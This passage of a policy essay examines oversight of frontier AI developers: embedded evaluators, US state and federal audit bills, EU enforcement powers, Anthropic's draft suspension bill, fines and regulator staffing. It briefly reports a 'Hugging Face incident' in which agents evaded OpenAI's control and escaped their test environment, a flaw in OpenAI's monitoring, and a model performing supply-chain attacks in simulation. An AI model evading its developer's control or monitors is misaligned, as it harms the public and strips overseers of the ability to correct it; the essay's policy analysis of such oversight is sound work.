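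OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called the promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. The pilots may still come closer to that promise. Transluce, by agreement with OpenAI, intends to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027.

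The restriction on internal models is particularly unfortunate because the Hugging Face incident involved an internal model. Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on them, but neither the public nor a competing laboratory with the same problem would learn about them from the report.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is reasonable for a security flaw that an attacker could use. But without a deadline, a company could delay an embarrassing report by saying the repair wasn't finished. A standard could allow 30 days, for example, and require a short public notice if the company needed longer.

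Evaluators who take no money can still depend on a company for access. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, although companies have provided access and free use of their models. After reviewing four developers in early 2026, METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had affected how it designed the review and how readily it challenged redactions. A public inspector with a legal right to return would not have to worry about being invited back.

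The evaluators also have no power to stop a training run. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations may not achieve much if their findings have little influence on development decisions. Only a law could give a finding consequences that the company cannot waive.

### State audit laws and bills

California's SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors but does not require an audit. Illinois's SB 315 does provide for outside audits of frontier developers. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports lawyers' view that the first federal draft appeared to borrow from frontier model laws in California, New York and Illinois.

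Two California bills focus on the auditors. One is Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, which in its original 2025 form would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI systems. A developer with a certificate would have gained a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification voluntarily, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. Like any defence based on compliance, it would also have weakened the incentive to do more than the minimum.

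AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, is more modest. The 2025 text would require AI auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out certain audits, let the public report auditors' misconduct, and limit auditors' ability to take jobs with the companies they audit. Enrolment would help the state learn who audits whom, but it would not by itself test whether auditors were competent, and companies could still choose and pay their own auditors.

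### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal began as a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. It would have required large developers to hire licensed independent auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft would also have frozen state laws about AI development for three years. Labour unions and consumer groups objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

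On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced a revised proposal as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill's duties increase with the size of the developer and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said the bill ties coverage to large investments in AI research and development so that it would not apply to start-ups.

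The bill sets one public standard, "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", and licenses competing verification organisations to judge whether developers meet it. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved inadequate. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this model of regulation, argues that competition would let verifiers improve their methods without waiting for Congress to rewrite the law.

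Competition could have the opposite effect if developers choose their verifier. In Gujarat, auditors competed for clients and gave them the results they wanted. Revoking licences would counter this only if the government repeated some of the verifiers' work, as the technicians did in the experiment. The government could not wait for a catastrophe to identify lenient verifiers, because catastrophes are rare and the purpose is to prevent them. "Adequate mitigation" is also vague enough that two competent verifiers could reach different conclusions about the same developer. A safe practice standard could reduce this disagreement by stating which tests and records verifiers must see.

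In November Trahan was reworking the bill. According to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would expand incident reporting. It would also add audit and disclosure duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to these changes or to the plan to preserve stricter state laws, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

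Like other unfinished bills, it will lapse in January 2027. Democrats will then hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. That is enough to pass the House, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 and 67 if everyone voted. Trahan's version would therefore still need Republican votes.

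### From a correction order to a suspension

The response to a checker's finding should be proportionate to the danger. If a log is missing, a regulator can order the developer to fix the fault by a set date and then have someone verify the fix. It can fine a developer that ignores the order or hides the fault. If an agent is escaping from its environment and the developer doesn't know why, the regulator may need to suspend the activity at once and decide on a fine later.

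A fine can be too small to deter a developer. Suppose a developer earns $50 million a day from a model and would have to withdraw it for ten days to repair a serious flaw, at a cost of $500 million. The June draft's maximum penalty was $1 million per violation per day, so a single violation lasting 60 days would cost at most $60 million. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum for large providers of general-purpose models, 3% of annual turnover, would come to about $550 million. Even that would not be enough if the developer thought it had only a 50% chance of being caught, because the expected fine would be about $275 million.

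A suspension can cost a company much more than a fine. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay a criminal penalty of about $244 million over the 737 MAX, as part of a settlement of more than $2.5 billion that went mostly to airlines and victims' families. The worldwide grounding of the aircraft, which lasted about 20 months in the United States, cost Boeing far more. The power to suspend therefore deters companies as well as protecting the public, but a mistaken suspension also does more damage than a mistaken fine.

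Regulators also need a way to penalise verifiers. If a verifier overlooked a fault that any competent examiner would have found, the government could make it repeat the work, limit the kinds of developer it may examine or revoke its licence. Revocation is a credible threat only if another verifier can take over. If two licensed verifiers served five developers, revoking one verifier's licence might leave several developers without a valid audit, so the government would be reluctant to do it. Temporary public examiners could take over those audits.

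### The EU's powers since August 2026

The European Commission has the broadest powers now in force over general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act against their providers, mostly through its AI Office:

1. It can demand documents and information.
2. If these aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. It can appoint independent experts and require access through the provider's software or to the source code.
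3. It can ask the provider to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk, and can restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it.
4. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach.

The Commission can also fine a provider that supplies misleading information or refuses access for an evaluation. Otherwise, a developer might refuse to cooperate and accept a small penalty to avoid a large one for what the evaluators would find. The provider can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

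The Commission can investigate and intervene over a missing test or a poor assessment, without first proving that a catastrophe is imminent. But its powers depend on the model being on the EU market. They are least clear for a research model that a company uses only in its American offices, which is where much of the danger in the Hugging Face incident arose.

### The threshold in Anthropic's draft bill

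The proposals in Washington would let the government use its strongest power only in emergencies. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order against a dangerous model. Fathom, which supports the bill, wants the government to be able to push companies to close gaps earlier, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

Anthropic circulated a competing draft in October 2026 that would require the government to get a judge's approval before suspending a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing Politico, reports that independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers periodically. If they found an "imminent enumerated risk", they would have 72 hours after completing their assessment to report it. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the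 model.

The judge could act only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. No other federal department or official could suspend the model's development or use.

The Hugging Face breach would probably have met the condition about its cause, because the agents had evaded OpenAI's control. It would almost certainly have failed the condition about size, because nobody died and there is no sign that the damage came near $1 billion. The government would have had to let the tests continue or rely on OpenAI to stop them, unless it could persuade a judge that a much worse attack was about to follow.

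Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, notes that the figures mirror those in California's AI laws. But SB 53 uses them to define the disasters that a developer must plan to prevent, while Anthropic's draft would use them to decide when the government may intervene. The figures are far more demanding in the draft because a government lawyer would have to prove that a disaster was close, whereas a company can reasonably plan years ahead for a remote one.

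The word "risk" is also a problem because it doesn't specify how likely the harm must be. Suppose evaluators think a model has a 5% chance of causing $20 billion in damage next month. The expected damage is $1 billion, and many people would want the model switched off. A judge might decide that a 5% chance is enough, or might require the disaster to be more likely than not. Congress could avoid years of argument by stating the necessary probability, or by letting the department order a short pause while the court considers the evidence.

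Critics also objected to the evaluators. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer, an AI policy publication, observed that the draft had no standards or licences for evaluators, so they could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, expected them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The draft prohibits payments that depend on the result, but this is a weak safeguard because evaluators may still want the same client to hire them again the following year, as the auditors in Gujarat did.

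Anthropic told Reuters that its proposal would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments" and would require developers to test their models, disclose the findings and obtain independent evaluations. It also conceded that its wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, but this does not address the high threshold. Bullock himself called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered, though he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

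Requiring a judge's approval is easier to justify than requiring that a catastrophe be imminent. In February 2026 the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon, and in June it forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. A government that can shut down a model on its own authority may use that power against a company it dislikes. Requiring approval from a judge who could rule on urgent orders within a day would provide some protection without making the government wait until a catastrophe is imminent.

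Leaving the decision to one department is also risky. After the second 737 MAX crash, aviation authorities in China and Europe grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. If only the FAA had had that power, the aircraft would have kept flying longer. The Anthropic draft would not bind European regulators, but enforcement within the United States would depend entirely on the Commerce Department being willing to go to court.

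### Whether regulators have the staff and skill

A regulator can have ample legal powers and still lack people who know how to use them. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the certification work it delegated. Existing AI bodies are much smaller. In 2025 the EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff, who also had to write guidance and support European AI research. Britain's AISI had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, but it cannot compel developers to do anything.

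The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests models by agreement with developers. The June draft would have given it $300 million over three years, an average of $100 million a year. If CAISI placed 20 inspectors at each of five developers, the 100 inspectors would cost $40 million a year at $400,000 a person, including equipment and overheads. At $1 million a person, which may be closer to what AI companies offer the best researchers, they would cost the full $100 million.

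Oversight of frontier AI is easier to staff than oversight of aviation in one respect, because there are so few firms. Small teams have also found serious problems that the developers missed. Two visiting researchers found the flaw in OpenAI's monitoring in about three weeks, and AISI learned that GPT-6 Astra would carry out supply-chain attacks in simulation.

A small team can't examine everything. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell, who works for a security firm, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected METR's staff at Anthropic to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Security firms sell similar services, so they have an interest in larger audits, but a rough calculation supports his point. A busy AI developer might produce 100,000 agent transcripts in a day. If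 six people each read 50 a day, they would need more than 300 working days to read them all.

Evaluators can use AI to read more material, but they then depend on the kind of system they are checking. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that one of the Hugging Face investigators found such help often wrong or overconfident. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Inspectors would need to check a sample of the AI's conclusions by hand and, where possible, use a model from a different developer.

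A regulator can enforce a specific standard without matching a developer's whole research staff. An inspector can confirm that a test environment had no outside connection without knowing how to train a frontier model. Judging a safety case requires much rarer skills, but a few public specialists could do it with help from outside experts, which the AI Act allows. Licensed verifiers could handle routine checks while public inspectors repeated a random sample of their work. If the verifiers examined 200 controls each year across five developers, repeating 10% of them would mean 20 checks a year, which even an office the size of CAISI could manage.

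The shortage of staff is therefore a strong objection to requiring officials to approve every model and training run. It is a much weaker objection to enforceable duties to isolate tests, keep records and respond to alarms, provided the regulator keeps enough experts of its own to recognise a bad audit.
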